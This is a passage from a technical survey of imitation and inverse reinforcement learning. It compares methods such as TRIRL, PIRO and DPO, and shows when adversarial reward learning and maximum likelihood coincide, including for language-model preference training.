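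Their experiments support the argument. Behaviour cloning from one complete trajectory did well early in training but then overfitted. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, it nearly matched the expert, as ValueDICE did. ValueDICE did poorly without its own regularizer, and letting it interact with the environment made little difference. When Li and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of ten trajectories, ValueDICE failed even with interaction, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic still worked. They attribute the failure to ValueDICE's lack of a target network.

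Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Kostrikov and colleagues had given behaviour cloning the same regularization as ValueDICE's policy. Their baseline, unlike Li and colleagues', learned the variance of its actions as well as the mean, and Li and colleagues found that learning both with shared layers hurt behaviour cloning. Li and colleagues say their results do not show that ValueDICE is weaker than behaviour cloning, and they fault the benchmarks. Movement in these benchmarks is nearly deterministic and starting states are similar, so a policy that copies one complete trajectory rarely leaves it.

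IQ-Learn's offline results are some evidence that value functions can help. Trained on a single subsampled demonstration, it matched the expert on a swinging-arm task and came close at pole balancing, outperforming behaviour cloning and ValueDICE. These are small tasks with discrete actions. Li and colleagues' findings also suggest that any such comparison needs a well-regularized baseline.

Li and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning already matches the tabular lower bound for offline methods up to logarithmic factors, and SPOIL's guarantee is consistent with this. In a tabular problem, one feature for each state-action pair always satisfies SPOIL's assumption, but the bound is then of order $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|H^4/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $|\mathcal S|H^2/\varepsilon$ for cloning a deterministic expert. SPOIL's bound can be better only when a short list of known features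 describes every policy's Q-function.

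## Keeping a learned reward while avoiding adversarial training

A robot that will always work under the conditions of its demonstrations needs only a policy. If those conditions may change, a reward is also useful, because an engineer can use it to train a new policy without collecting new demonstrations. The engineer can also inspect the reward before training, for example to check that a car loses reward for leaving its lane. Many of the methods discussed so far do not produce a reward that can be used this way. By the end of successful training, GAIL's reward is constant and SFM's weights are close to zero. IQ-Learn's reward depends on the original dynamics.

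Suppose an expert takes route A on 70 per cent of trips because it is usually faster. With a reward of $\log 0.7$ for route A and $\log 0.3$ for route B, a new learner that maximizes reward plus entropy chooses the routes in exactly the same proportions as the expert. But if roadworks slow down route A, that learner still prefers it, whereas a learner rewarded for short travel times would switch to route B. An engineer can use the first reward to train a new learner from scratch in the original environment, but the reward does not transfer to changed dynamics.

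### Replacing the game with a bound or a likelihood

GAIL's reward supports only a small policy step because the density ratio behind it describes the current policy. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, try to remove this restriction by penalizing departures from that policy. If $\tilde\pi$ is the current policy, the next one maximizes

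$$\mathbb E_{d^{\pi}}\Bigl[\log\frac{d^{\pi_E}(s,a)}{d^{\tilde\pi}(s,a)}+\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\Bigr].$$

The first two terms form a fixed reward, and the third is an entropy bonus. In the earlier example, where the learner takes route A on 90 per cent of trips and the expert takes it on half, the second term makes the reward of both routes $\log 0.5$, so the learner takes each half the time after one round. Arenz and Neumann argue that the objective is a lower bound on the negative Kullback-Leibler divergence from learner to expert, and equals it at $\tilde\pi$, so any improvement in the objective brings the learner closer to the expert. They also show that AIRL optimizes this objective, and conclude that AIRL does not need small policy steps.

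However, the published penalty is too weak for problems with many steps. The bound requires the divergence between whole trajectories, which is a sum over steps, but the formula uses an average, which is smaller by a factor of $H=1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose the commuter chooses a road once and then stays on it, with $\gamma=0.99$. The density ratio now rewards road B at every later step, while the penalty applies only at the junction. Fully optimizing this objective makes the learner take road B on almost every trip, and its divergence from the expert rises from 0.37 to 0.69. With a penalty $H$ times as large, the learner would take each road half the time. AIRL has the weaker penalty, so it still needs small update steps.

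The argument also assumes an exact density ratio. Arenz and Neumann tested an offline version on the half-cheetah that took 10,000 policy gradient steps per round, while ValueDICE worked best with one step. The offline version failed to learn when it started from a random policy, whose states and actions barely overlap with the expert's, so they started it from a policy trained by behaviour cloning.

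Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, choose the reward whose soft-optimal policy gives the expert's actions the highest probability. Computing the exact gradient would require solving for that policy at every reward update. Their algorithm instead takes one policy improvement step, samples one trajectory each from the learner and the expert, and takes one gradient step that raises the reward along the expert's trajectory relative to the learner's. Over $K$ rounds, the reward's step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, so the reward changes slowly enough for the policy to stay close to soft-optimal. The policy's average distance from the soft-optimal one and the average squared gradient of the likelihood then both fall as $1/\sqrt K$, so reducing either to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. The algorithm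 reaches the global optimum with a linear reward, but may stop at any stationary point with a neural network. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) provides further guarantees for neural-network rewards if the network is sufficiently wide. With one demonstration on each of five simulated robots, Zeng and colleagues' method achieved 79 to 101 per cent of the expert's return.

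### Shrinking the reward step to fit the policy

In this single-loop method, the policy lags behind the optimal policy for the current reward. Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning (TRIRL), by Diwan and colleagues, instead adjusts the reward after each policy update so that the new policy is optimal for the adjusted reward.

Suppose that $\pi_i$ is soft-optimal for the current reward $r_i$. TRIRL first forms a provisional reward,

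$$\tilde r=(1-\varepsilon)\,r_i+\varepsilon\beta\log\frac{d^{\pi_E}}{d^{\pi_i}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ (here a step size, not the target error) lies between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ weighs matching the expert against entropy. This update is in function space, which means that it changes the reward's value at every state-action pair directly instead of adjusting network weights. Optimizing a policy fully for $\tilde r$ would bring back the inner loop. TRIRL searches only within a trust region, the set of policies whose average Kullback-Leibler divergence from $\pi_i$ stays below a limit.

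Let $\eta\ge0$ be the Lagrange multiplier for that limit, which acts as a price on moving away from $\pi_i$. The policy then maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\Bigl[\tilde r-\log\pi-\eta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_i}\Bigr]=(1+\eta)\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\Bigl[\frac{\tilde r+\eta\log\pi_i}{1+\eta}-\log\pi\Bigr].$$

The right-hand side is an unconstrained reward-plus-entropy problem, so the best policy in the trust region is globally soft-optimal for the reward $(\tilde r+\eta\log\pi_i)/(1+\eta)$. This result is Diwan and colleagues' lemma.

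Their theorem simplifies this reward. Because $\pi_i$ is soft-optimal for $r_i$, we have $\log\pi_i=r_i+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_i(s')]-V_i(s)$. The value terms cancel along each trajectory, as they do in IQ-Learn, so dropping them does not change the best policy. Substituting the definition of $\tilde r$ leaves

$$r_{i+1}=\Bigl(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\eta}\Bigr)r_i+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\eta}\,\beta\log\frac{d^{\pi_E}}{d^{\pi_i}}.$$

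This is the original update with a smaller step. The new policy came from a local search, but it is globally optimal under $r_{i+1}$.

For example, a step of $\varepsilon=0.5$ with $\eta=4$ becomes $0.5/5=0.1$. Suppose the learner uses route A on 90 per cent of trips, the expert uses it on half, and $\beta=10$. The current reward for A exceeds that for B by $\log 9\approx2.20$, and the log density ratio for A is lower by the same amount. The provisional reward for A minus that for B is $0.5\times2.20-0.5\times10\times2.20\approx-9.89$. Full optimization would send almost every trip to route B, but the trust region stops the learner at 45 per cent on route A. With the corrected step, the difference is $0.9\times2.20-0.1\times10\times2.20\approx-0.22$, and the soft-optimal policy for that reward takes route A with probability $1/(1+e^{0.22})\approx0.45$.

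### The algorithm and its approximations

Training starts from a constant reward and a uniform policy, which is soft-optimal for it, and repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy and train a classifier on its data and the expert's. The classifier's log-ratio estimates $\log(d^{\pi_E}/d^{\pi_i})$.
2. Form the provisional reward $\tilde r$ with step $\varepsilon$.
3. Improve the policy on $\tilde r$ within the trust region, and record $\eta$.
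4. Recompute the reward with step $\varepsilon/(1+\eta)$.

The classifier resembles GAIL's discriminator but does not have to stay in balance with the policy, and making it more accurate only improves the estimated ratio. On a simulated ant, TRIRL performed well whether the classifier took a tenth as many gradient steps as the policy or 20 times as many, while GAIL was highly sensitive to the relative number of steps.

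The reward depends on every classifier trained so far. To save memory, Diwan and colleagues keep only about the last hundred and fit one network to the contribution of the older ones. They obtain $\eta$ in one of two ways. In the variant that follows the theory, the engineer sets $\eta$ as a fixed penalty, but a suitable value depends on the scale of the reward. The other variant enforces a limit in every state and uses the largest multiplier in the batch. This departs from the theorem, which has one multiplier for an average constraint, and in many states the reward changes less than the policy does.

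On a small grid world, where occupancy measures can be computed exactly, the algorithm recovered the expert's policy. The learner's divergence from the expert fell in every round, and the learned reward matched the true one except for differences that did not affect the best policy.

On larger problems, the classifier only estimates the density ratio, and the policy optimizer only approximates the best policy in the trust region. If $\pi_i$ is not optimal for $r_i$, the substitution for $\log\pi_i$ fails, and the next round starts with an error in the corrected reward. Even the exact version needs a small enough step, because the proof of steady improvement shows only that the reward update points in the right direction. Diwan and colleagues warn that training may not converge if the trust region is too loose and may be prohibitively slow if it is too tight.

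### Eight control tasks

Diwan and colleagues ran their main experiments on five standard simulated bodies and on models of two Unitree robots, the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid G1. The G1 tasks were walking and running, and their demonstrations came from motion capture and did not include actions. For the other tasks, each learner received 30 demonstrations from a trained policy. They tuned every method separately on each task and ran it with 20 random seeds.

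On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1, TRIRL's interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) was 0.79, or 2.4 times GAIL's 0.33. LS-IQ scored 0.18, AIRL 0.17, and AMP, an adversarial method with a squared-error discriminator, 0.12. The theorem does not fully cover the TRIRL variant that scored 0.79. The variant that follows the theory scored 0.63 and did poorly on the G1.

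An ablation suggests that much of the gain comes from the corrected reward. GAIL did poorly even with the same trust-region optimizer, and so did TRIRL without the reward correction.

The aggregate leaves out Successor Feature Matching (SFM), which Diwan and colleagues tested separately on the five standard bodies. SFM scored slightly higher than TRIRL on the half-cheetah, 1.07 to 1.05, but lower on the other four. The largest gap was on the ant, where SFM scored 0.36 and TRIRL 1.00. On average, TRIRL scored 0.90 and SFM 0.64, a ratio of 1.4.

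TRIRL also needs a lot of simulation. Its policy optimizer uses only fresh data, and training on the standard bodies took roughly 30 to 80 million environment steps, whereas Jain and colleagues trained SFM for one million steps per task. For the comparison with LS-IQ, Diwan and colleagues had to change LS-IQ's settings to keep training times manageable, because it relies on soft actor-critic, which benefits less from thousands of parallel simulations.

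### Limiting how far the reward moves

TRIRL limits the policy update and then corrects the reward. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* limits the reward update instead, and maximizes the same likelihood as Zeng and colleagues do.

The likelihood $\ell(\theta)$ of the expert's actions is hard to optimize because every change in the reward parameters $\theta$ changes the soft-optimal policy too. The framework, TRRO, therefore holds the policy fixed at $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the soft-optimal policy for the current parameters, and uses the approximation $\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)=J(\pi_E,r_\theta)-J(\pi_{\text{old}},r_\theta)$, where $J$ includes the learner's entropy. For finitely many actions and bounded rewards, the paper proves that

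$$\ell(\theta)\ \ge\ \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)-C\max_{s,a}\bigl|r_\theta(s,a)-r_{\text{old}}(s,a)\bigr|.$$

The two sides are equal at the old parameters. If the learner maximizes the right-hand side and then solves for the new soft-optimal policy exactly, the likelihood cannot fall.

This guarantee does not make the reward improve, because its right-hand side is highest when the reward does not change at all. Changing the reward by at most $\delta$ at every pair can raise $\ell_{\text{old}}$ by at most $2H\delta$, while the penalty rises by $C\delta$, and $C$ is always larger than $2H$. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task with two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, $C$ is about 111,374 and $2H$ is 20.

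The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces $C$ with an adjustable coefficient, measures the reward change by the root of summed squares over sampled pairs, and replaces the exact policy with a few rounds of soft actor-critic. The coefficient rises by half when the reward changes by more than 1.5 times a target amount, and falls when the change is too small. On CartPole, the adjustable coefficient gave an average return of 314, compared with 19 for the theoretical constant. The theorem does not cover PIRO, because the proof requires that constant.

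The paper reports these returns, from one demonstration per task except for the robotic hand, which had ten:

| Task | GAIL | IQ-Learn | Zeng and colleagues | PIRO | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 997 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 508 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 | 5,501 |
| Walker | 4,158 | 3,023 | 4,795 | 5,644 | 5,525 |
| Hopper | 3,536 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 | 3,633 |
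| Half-cheetah | 1,299 | 3,826 | 11,873 | 12,587 | 12,266 |
| Ant in a small maze | 5.2 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 25.7 | 35.6 |
| Ant in a medium maze | 1.3 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 9.4 | 26.9 |
| Ant in a large maze | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| Robotic hand turning a pen | −9 | −752 | −251 | 254 | 1,063 |

PIRO's advantage is largest in the mazes. PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, about as long as Zeng and colleagues' method and far longer than GAIL, which took 3 to 14 seconds.

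The source of PIRO's advantage is unclear. Its listed settings use one reward gradient step per iteration. At the start of that step the new and old rewards are identical, so the penalty has no useful gradient and the pseudocode reduces to Zeng and colleagues' algorithm. The baselines are also sensitive to the set-up. f-IRL, which learns a state-only reward by matching the expert's state distribution, scored 4,572 on the ant task in Zeng and colleagues' tests but only 980 in PIRO's, although both used demonstrations from the same source.

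In a test on twenty 12-minute videos of meerkats in a zoo, PIRO reproduced how often the animals visited each part of their enclosure more closely than AIRL or IQ-Learn did. No true reward exists for meerkats, so this test measures only imitation.

### Retraining and transfer

Diwan and colleagues tested whether a learned reward works without the policy it was trained alongside. They froze the reward and trained new policies from scratch, both in the original environment and in an altered one. To alter the environments, they flipped a maze, shortened and disabled the ant's front legs, and subjected the half-cheetah to a headwind or Martian gravity. Scores again run from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the expert.

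| Task | TRIRL: original training | TRIRL: retrained | TRIRL: altered environment | AIRL: original training | AIRL: retrained | AIRL: altered environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 (wind), 0.30 (Mars) | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.16 (wind), −0.10 (Mars) |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | Not tested | 0.68 | 0.12 | Not tested |

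TRIRL's rewards were much more reusable than AIRL's. But the ant's score fell by almost a third after retraining in the original environment, where nothing would be lost if the theorem held exactly. AIRL imitated better than TRIRL on the hopper during the original training. These tests used a version of TRIRL whose reward is linear in features that a network builds from quantities chosen by the engineer, such as body speed or torso height. Diwan and colleagues found that such choices can greatly improve the learned reward, so part of TRIRL's advantage may come from the features.

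Restricting what the reward can depend on helps because the demonstrations do not identify a single reward. Adding a term like AIRL's correction $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged in the original environment, but may mislead a learner once the dynamics change. A reward that depends only on the state is less able to include such terms. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* reports that a PIRO reward for landing a simulated spacecraft still worked after the researchers added wind, but the paper shows only example landings, some of which failed.

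Zeng and colleagues repeated Fu and colleagues' disabled-ant test with a state-only reward. A reward learned from one demonstration on the intact ant gave a return of 188 on the disabled one, compared with 130 for AIRL, −1 for IQ-Learn and 320 for the true reward. But when they reran their whole method on the disabled ant with the same demonstration, the return was 222. An engineer who still has the demonstrations and can run the learner in the new environment may therefore get better results by learning a new reward than by transferring the old one.

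## When the game and maximum likelihood are the same problem

Methods that learn a reward usually either match the expert's feature totals, as in Ziebart and colleagues' entropy-regularized game, or maximize the likelihood of the expert's actions, as Zeng and colleagues do. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out when the two are the same problem. Behaviour cloning also maximizes a likelihood, so their answer affects whether an engineer gains anything by solving the game.

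### One identity for both losses

Let $\beta>0$ be the weight on entropy. With the reward player moving first, the game is

$$\min_{r\in R}\ \max_{\pi}\ J(\pi,r)+\beta\,\mathcal H(\pi)-J(\pi_E,r).$$

The reward player looks for a reward under which the expert falls least short of the best regularized return. The soft-optimal policy attains that return. With $\beta$ included, it is

$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=e^{(Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s))/\beta},\qquad Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb E[V_{h+1}(s')],$$

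with $V_{H+1}=0$. Its value is $J^*(r)=\mathbb E[V_1(s_1)]$, so one demonstration contributes $J^*(r)-\sum_h r_h(s_h,a_h)$ to the game's loss.

Maximum likelihood instead evaluates $r$ by the probabilities that this policy gives to the recorded actions. Taking logarithms,

$$-\beta\log\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)=V_h(s_h)-r_h(s_h,a_h)-\mathbb E[V_{h+1}(s')].$$

The expectation covers every possible next state, but the demonstration records only one. Write $u_h=V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-\mathbb E[V_{h+1}(s')]$ for the difference, and $u_0=V_1(s_1)-J^*(r)$ for the starting state. When we sum over the steps, the values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

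$$-\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)=J^*(r)-\sum_{h=1}^{H}r_h(s_h,a_h)+\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}u_h.$$

The left side is the negative log-likelihood times $\beta$. The right side is the game's loss plus a luck term in $u_h$, which measures how much better the next state was than the average one. Because $u_h$ has mean zero whichever policy chose the actions, the two losses are equal up to the factor $\beta$ when demonstrations are unlimited, and they have the same minimizers.

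With finite data, the randomness in the recorded transitions does not average out exactly, so the two losses generally differ. They still agree if the dynamics are deterministic and either the starting state is fixed or the learner computes $J^*$ from the demonstrations' own starting states. Deterministic dynamics allow only one next state, which makes every $u_h$ zero.

The other case is a reward of the form $r_h(s,a)=\beta\log p_h(a\mid s)$ for some policy $p$. At the last step, $V_H(s)=\beta\log\sum_a p_H(a\mid s)=0$. By backward induction, $V_h$ is zero at every step, so all next states have equal value, even under random dynamics. Since $J^*$ is also zero, the game's loss is $\beta$ times the behaviour cloning loss. Behaviour cloning over a policy class is therefore the regularized game over the rewards $\beta\log p$. The commuter's rewards of $\log 0.7$ and $\log 0.3$, which did not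 transfer to changed roads, had this form.

A one-step problem shows both losses in full. Let the first of two actions have reward $\theta$ and the second 0, with $\beta=1$, and let 7 of 10 demonstrations choose the first. The best regularized return is $\log(1+e^\theta)$ and the demonstrations' average reward is $0.7\theta$, so the game's loss is

$$\log(1+e^\theta)-0.7\,\theta.$$

The policy chooses the first action with probability $e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$. The average negative log-likelihood is $0.7\,[\log(1+e^\theta)-\theta]+0.3\log(1+e^\theta)$, which is the same function. It is smallest at $\theta=\log(7/3)\approx0.85$, where the policy chooses the first action with probability 0.7.

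### Why only the game stays convex

The game's loss is convex in the reward, for the same reason as in the maximum causal entropy method. The luck term is a difference between convex functions, so adding it can make the loss non-convex.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, $x$ and $y$, two actions, $a$ and $b$, and two steps. From $x$, action $a$ leads to $y$, and action $b$ leads to either state with equal probability. Only the second step pays: action $a$ earns $\theta_x$ in $x$ or $\theta_y$ in $y$, and $b$ earns nothing. In the single demonstration, the expert takes $b$, arrives in $y$ and takes $a$. With $\beta=1$, the identity splits the negative log-likelihood as follows:

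| Weights $(\theta_x,\theta_y)$ | Game's loss | Luck term | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,4)$ | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| $(-4,2)$ | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |
| Midpoint, $(-1,3)$ | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |

The likelihood loss is not convex, because it can be higher at the midpoint between two rewards than at either of them. A gradient method that minimizes it could therefore stop at a poor reward. Zeng and colleagues' update avoids this problem when rewards are linear, because it is a gradient step on the game's loss.

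Convexity also lets no-regret play solve the game. If both players' regret over $K$ rounds grows like $\sqrt K$, the loss of the average reward is within order $1/\sqrt K$ of the minimum. The guarantee for the unregularized game applied to the mixture of policies instead.

### Rates of order 1/n

Suppose the reward is $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$ for $d$ known features with bounded totals. Estimating the expert's feature totals from $n$ demonstrations adds to the loss a linear term whose slope is the estimation error, of order $1/\sqrt n$. The minimizer moves in proportion to this slope. Because the loss has zero slope at its minimum, the excess loss grows with the square of that movement and is of order $1/n$. The harder part of the proof is showing that the curvature does not change too quickly near the minimum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do this by bounding its relative change, a property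 called pseudo-self-concordance.

Let $\theta_*$ be the best weights for unlimited data, $M$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss there, and $\Sigma_E$ the covariance of the expert's feature totals across trajectories. For large enough $n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$(\hat\theta-\theta_*)^\top M(\hat\theta-\theta_*)\ \lesssim\ \frac{d_{\text{eff}}\log(1/\delta)}{n},\qquad d_{\text{eff}}=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_E M^{-1}),$$

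up to a term that falls as $1/n^2$. The excess Kullback-Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectories has the same bound divided by $\beta$. Because of the weighting by $M$, an error in the weights counts only to the extent that it changes behaviour.

In the one-step problem, $M$ and $\Sigma_E$ both equal $0.7\times0.3=0.21$, so $d_{\text{eff}}=1$. With ten demonstrations, the large-sample standard error of $\theta$ is $1/\sqrt{2.1}\approx0.69$, so the estimate of 0.85 is very rough, but the expected divergence, $1/(2n)$, is only 0.05. A learner can therefore imitate the expert fairly well while its estimate of the reward remains uncertain.

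The theorem requires linear rewards and a positive entropy weight. Every direction in weight space must also affect behaviour, though the learner can drop directions that do not. Unlike earlier guarantees for recovering a reward, the theorem does not assume a minimum probability of visiting each state. It also allows for experts outside the model, in which case the comparison is with the best reward in the class. It takes effect above a sample size that depends on the entropy weight and the curvature. A version without this threshold has larger constants.

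No estimator can improve on the rate by more than logarithmic factors when the dynamics are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for some reward in the class. Even if the learner already knows the weights to within a small neighbourhood, the weighted squared error is at least of order $\beta d/n$ with probability at least one half. In this setting $d_{\text{eff}}=\beta d$, so this lower bound matches the upper bound up to those factors.

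Random transitions increase $d_{\text{eff}}$ because luck adds variance to the expert's feature totals. If the recorded drives met unusually many red lights, the average speed is low and the game puts less weight on speed. The likelihood depends only on which action the driver chose in each state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore expect likelihood over rewards to need less data here, though their paper contains no experiments. However, the likelihood loss is not convex, and they leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and computationally tractable, even in small tabular problems.

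They also derive a guarantee that holds at every sample size for maximum likelihood over a class of rewards. When no reward in the class explains the expert exactly, however, the bound depends on the largest ratio of the expert's trajectory probability to the best model's, which can be infinite.

Foster and colleagues obtain the same $d/n$ rate for cloning a policy whose log-probabilities are, up to normalization, linear in $d$ features. The choice between the two routes then depends on whether the expert can be described more briefly by a reward or by a policy.

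### The same equivalence in language models

Language models are a useful test case because their dynamics are deterministic and known. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action appends one token (a word or part of a word). Supervised fine-tuning on written answers is behaviour cloning. Developers also train on preferences, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one labelled.

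*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using such pairs. Offline methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), adjust the policy's probabilities directly. Online methods first fit a reward model to the pairs, then run reinforcement learning on the policy's own answers.

The usual reward model assigns a score $r(\tau)$ to a whole answer $\tau$ and gives the first of two answers a probability of being preferred of

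$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(\tau_1)-r(\tau_2))}}.$$

Without DPO's penalty for departing from the starting model, an offline method fits the same formula with $r_\pi(\tau)=\sum_h\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)$ as the score. If the reward class contains exactly these functions, both methods solve the same fitting problem, and the learned reward is the log-probability of the offline method's policy $\hat\pi$. The soft-optimal policy for that reward gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(\tau)}=\hat\pi(\tau)$. These probabilities already sum to one, so reinforcement learning returns $\hat\pi$. This is the $\beta\log p$ construction with $\beta=1$. The theorem assumes exact optimization, and a second version includes DPO's penalty.

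Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for SPIN, a self-play method that trains a model to raise the probability of demonstrations relative to its own samples. With a linear loss, the term for the model's own samples has an expected gradient of zero, because the probabilities of all answers sum to one. Each update therefore equals the supervised update on average, so SPIN with this loss reduces to behaviour cloning despite looking adversarial.

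Information theory supports the same conclusion. A reward model cannot contain more information about human judgments than the pairs it learned from, and the policy's samples add no new judgments.

### A difference the equivalence does not predict

Online methods nevertheless do better in practice. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of forum posts, using Pythia language models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models on about 117,000 written summaries, then used about 93,000 preference pairs. Each reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, with one linear layer added.

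Both methods used DPO as the optimizer. The online method sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new preference pair. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 test prompts. The online method's win rate stayed 10 to 12 percentage points above the offline method's as the number of preference pairs varied.

A further round of online training also improved a policy that DPO had already trained, although it used no new human data. The classical argument for interaction, that a learner can practise recovering from its mistakes, does not obviously apply here, since a language model cannot delete a token. Swamy and colleagues examined several other explanations:

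| Proposed reason | Evidence against it as a full explanation |
|---|---|
| Feedback on the policy's own answers is more useful | The feedback comes from a reward model trained on the same pairs, and exact planning could find the best policy without sampling |
| Offline methods fail to stay close to the starting model | The difference remained when both methods used the same regularizer |
| Extra samples make optimization easier | Nearly tripling the online training set barely improved the win rate |
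| Reward models can learn from more varied data | Online training still improved on DPO when all the pairs came from one model |

A fifth explanation is that reward models generalize better than policies. In the experiments, reward models that score whole answers did predict held-out preferences better than policies used as reward models, and they were better at picking the best of many samples. But both started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same pairs, so the difference in generalization itself needs an explanation.

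### Checking can be simpler than generating

Swamy and colleagues propose that a good summary is easier to recognize than to write. They call the reward model a verifier, the policy a generator, and the difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap. If a network needs fewer examples to learn a simpler function, reward learning, the first stage, will find a simple reward even when the reward class contains complicated ones. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline training has to search the whole policy class.

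The two methods give different results because they search different sets of policies, which is consistent with the equivalence. Let $R_{\text{sim}}$ be the simple rewards and $\Pi(R_{\text{sim}})$ the policies that are soft-optimal for them. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-stage method gives the maximum-likelihood policy within $\Pi(R_{\text{sim}})$ if the policy class can represent the soft-optimal policy exactly and the resulting policy's log-probability belongs to $R_{\text{sim}}$.

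Searching over goals instead of policies can greatly reduce the number of candidates. In a maze with 100 cells and four moves in each, there are $4^{100}$ deterministic policies, so $\log|\Pi|\approx139$. If the expert always takes the shortest route to one unknown cell, with a fixed rule for ties, there are only 100 candidate goals, and the logarithm is 4.6. Since the behaviour cloning bound is proportional to $\log|\Pi|$, searching over goals needs about a thirtieth of the demonstrations for the same guarantee. But the learner needs to know the maze, or explore it, to turn a goal into a policy.

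In principle, a reward and its soft-optimal policy determine each other, up to changes in the reward that do not affect behaviour. The conversion is much harder in one direction. For a language model with $\beta=1$,

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{\tau}e^{r(\tau)},$$

where the sum covers every complete answer that continues from $s$ with token $a$. Computing $Q$ from $r$ therefore means solving the planning problem, but computing the policy from $Q$ takes only an exponential and a normalization. DPO fits the policy's token scores, which amount to a Q-function, so it has to learn the result of the planning from data. The same concern applies to IQ-Learn, because its penalty favours small rewards, which can still be complicated.

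### Testing the explanation

Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries almost as well as reward models the size of the policy, and larger ones did no better. This suggests that checking summaries is comparatively simple.

Swamy and colleagues then tried to remove the difference in difficulty. In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, with a limit of five tokens instead of 53, so that generating required little planning. Online training improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In another test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. A perfect verifier would have to store the reference summaries, which a generator could then copy. Online training did not improve on DPO, but another pass of offline training helped slightly, so there was still room for improvement.

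Both results match the prediction, but both have other possible explanations. The experiments sampled at a low temperature, so many of the 25 two-word summaries may have been identical, leaving the reward model little to rank. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model could not see the reference summary when it scored an answer, so it may have been inaccurate. An inaccurate reward model would remove the benefit of online training, whatever normally causes that benefit.

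The constant 10-to-12-point difference is also hard to interpret. With unlimited preference data, a simple reward should lose its advantage, because the data would determine the policy everywhere. Swamy and colleagues reply that they had far too few pairs to see this happen, which is plausible but leaves the prediction untested.

Incomplete optimization is another possible cause of online training's advantage. The theorem assumes that each method reaches its optimum, but offline training made only one or two passes over the data. Online training also improved a combined measure of data likelihood and closeness to the starting model, so its advantage did not depend on GPT-4o's judgments. But this improvement may also mean that offline training stopped short of the best policy. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot conclusively rule out the competing explanations. Their evidence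 comes from one summarization dataset and models much smaller than current ones, and they did not directly measure the complexity of the learned functions.

The argument also assumes that a reward can represent the preferences. Swamy, whose 2026 thesis includes a version of the argument, gives a counterexample in which raters prefer $a$ to $c$, $c$ to $d$, and $d$ to $a$. No reward can represent this cycle. The thesis replaces the reward model with a game between two policies, each trained to produce the answer raters prefer. Because the game is symmetric, one policy can train against its own samples, so this game also needs no separate opponent. In the counterexample, if a policy chooses $a$, $c$ and $d$ with equal probability, no alternative wins more than half of its comparisons against that policy.

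### Learning rewards from written answers

The theory applies to demonstrations as well as preferences. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) review language-model alignment from this point of view in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) formulates inverse reinforcement learning as supervised fine-tuning with the added constraint that the policy must be optimal for some reward. By the $\beta\log p$ construction, this constraint excludes no policy in the class if optimal means soft-optimal and the allowed rewards include the log-probabilities of every such policy. The constraint can reduce the amount of data needed only if the reward class is narrower. The 2026 paper also supports inverse reinforcement learning by citing the quadratic bound for behaviour cloning, which Foster and colleagues had already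 improved for many problems.

Swamy and colleagues cite four studies from 2024 and 2025, including the one that introduced SPIN, in which interactive training on demonstrations did better than ordinary next-token prediction. SPIN with a linear loss has the same expected update as supervised fine-tuning, so any advantage of the original method must come from something the theorem doesn't cover, such as its nonlinear loss.

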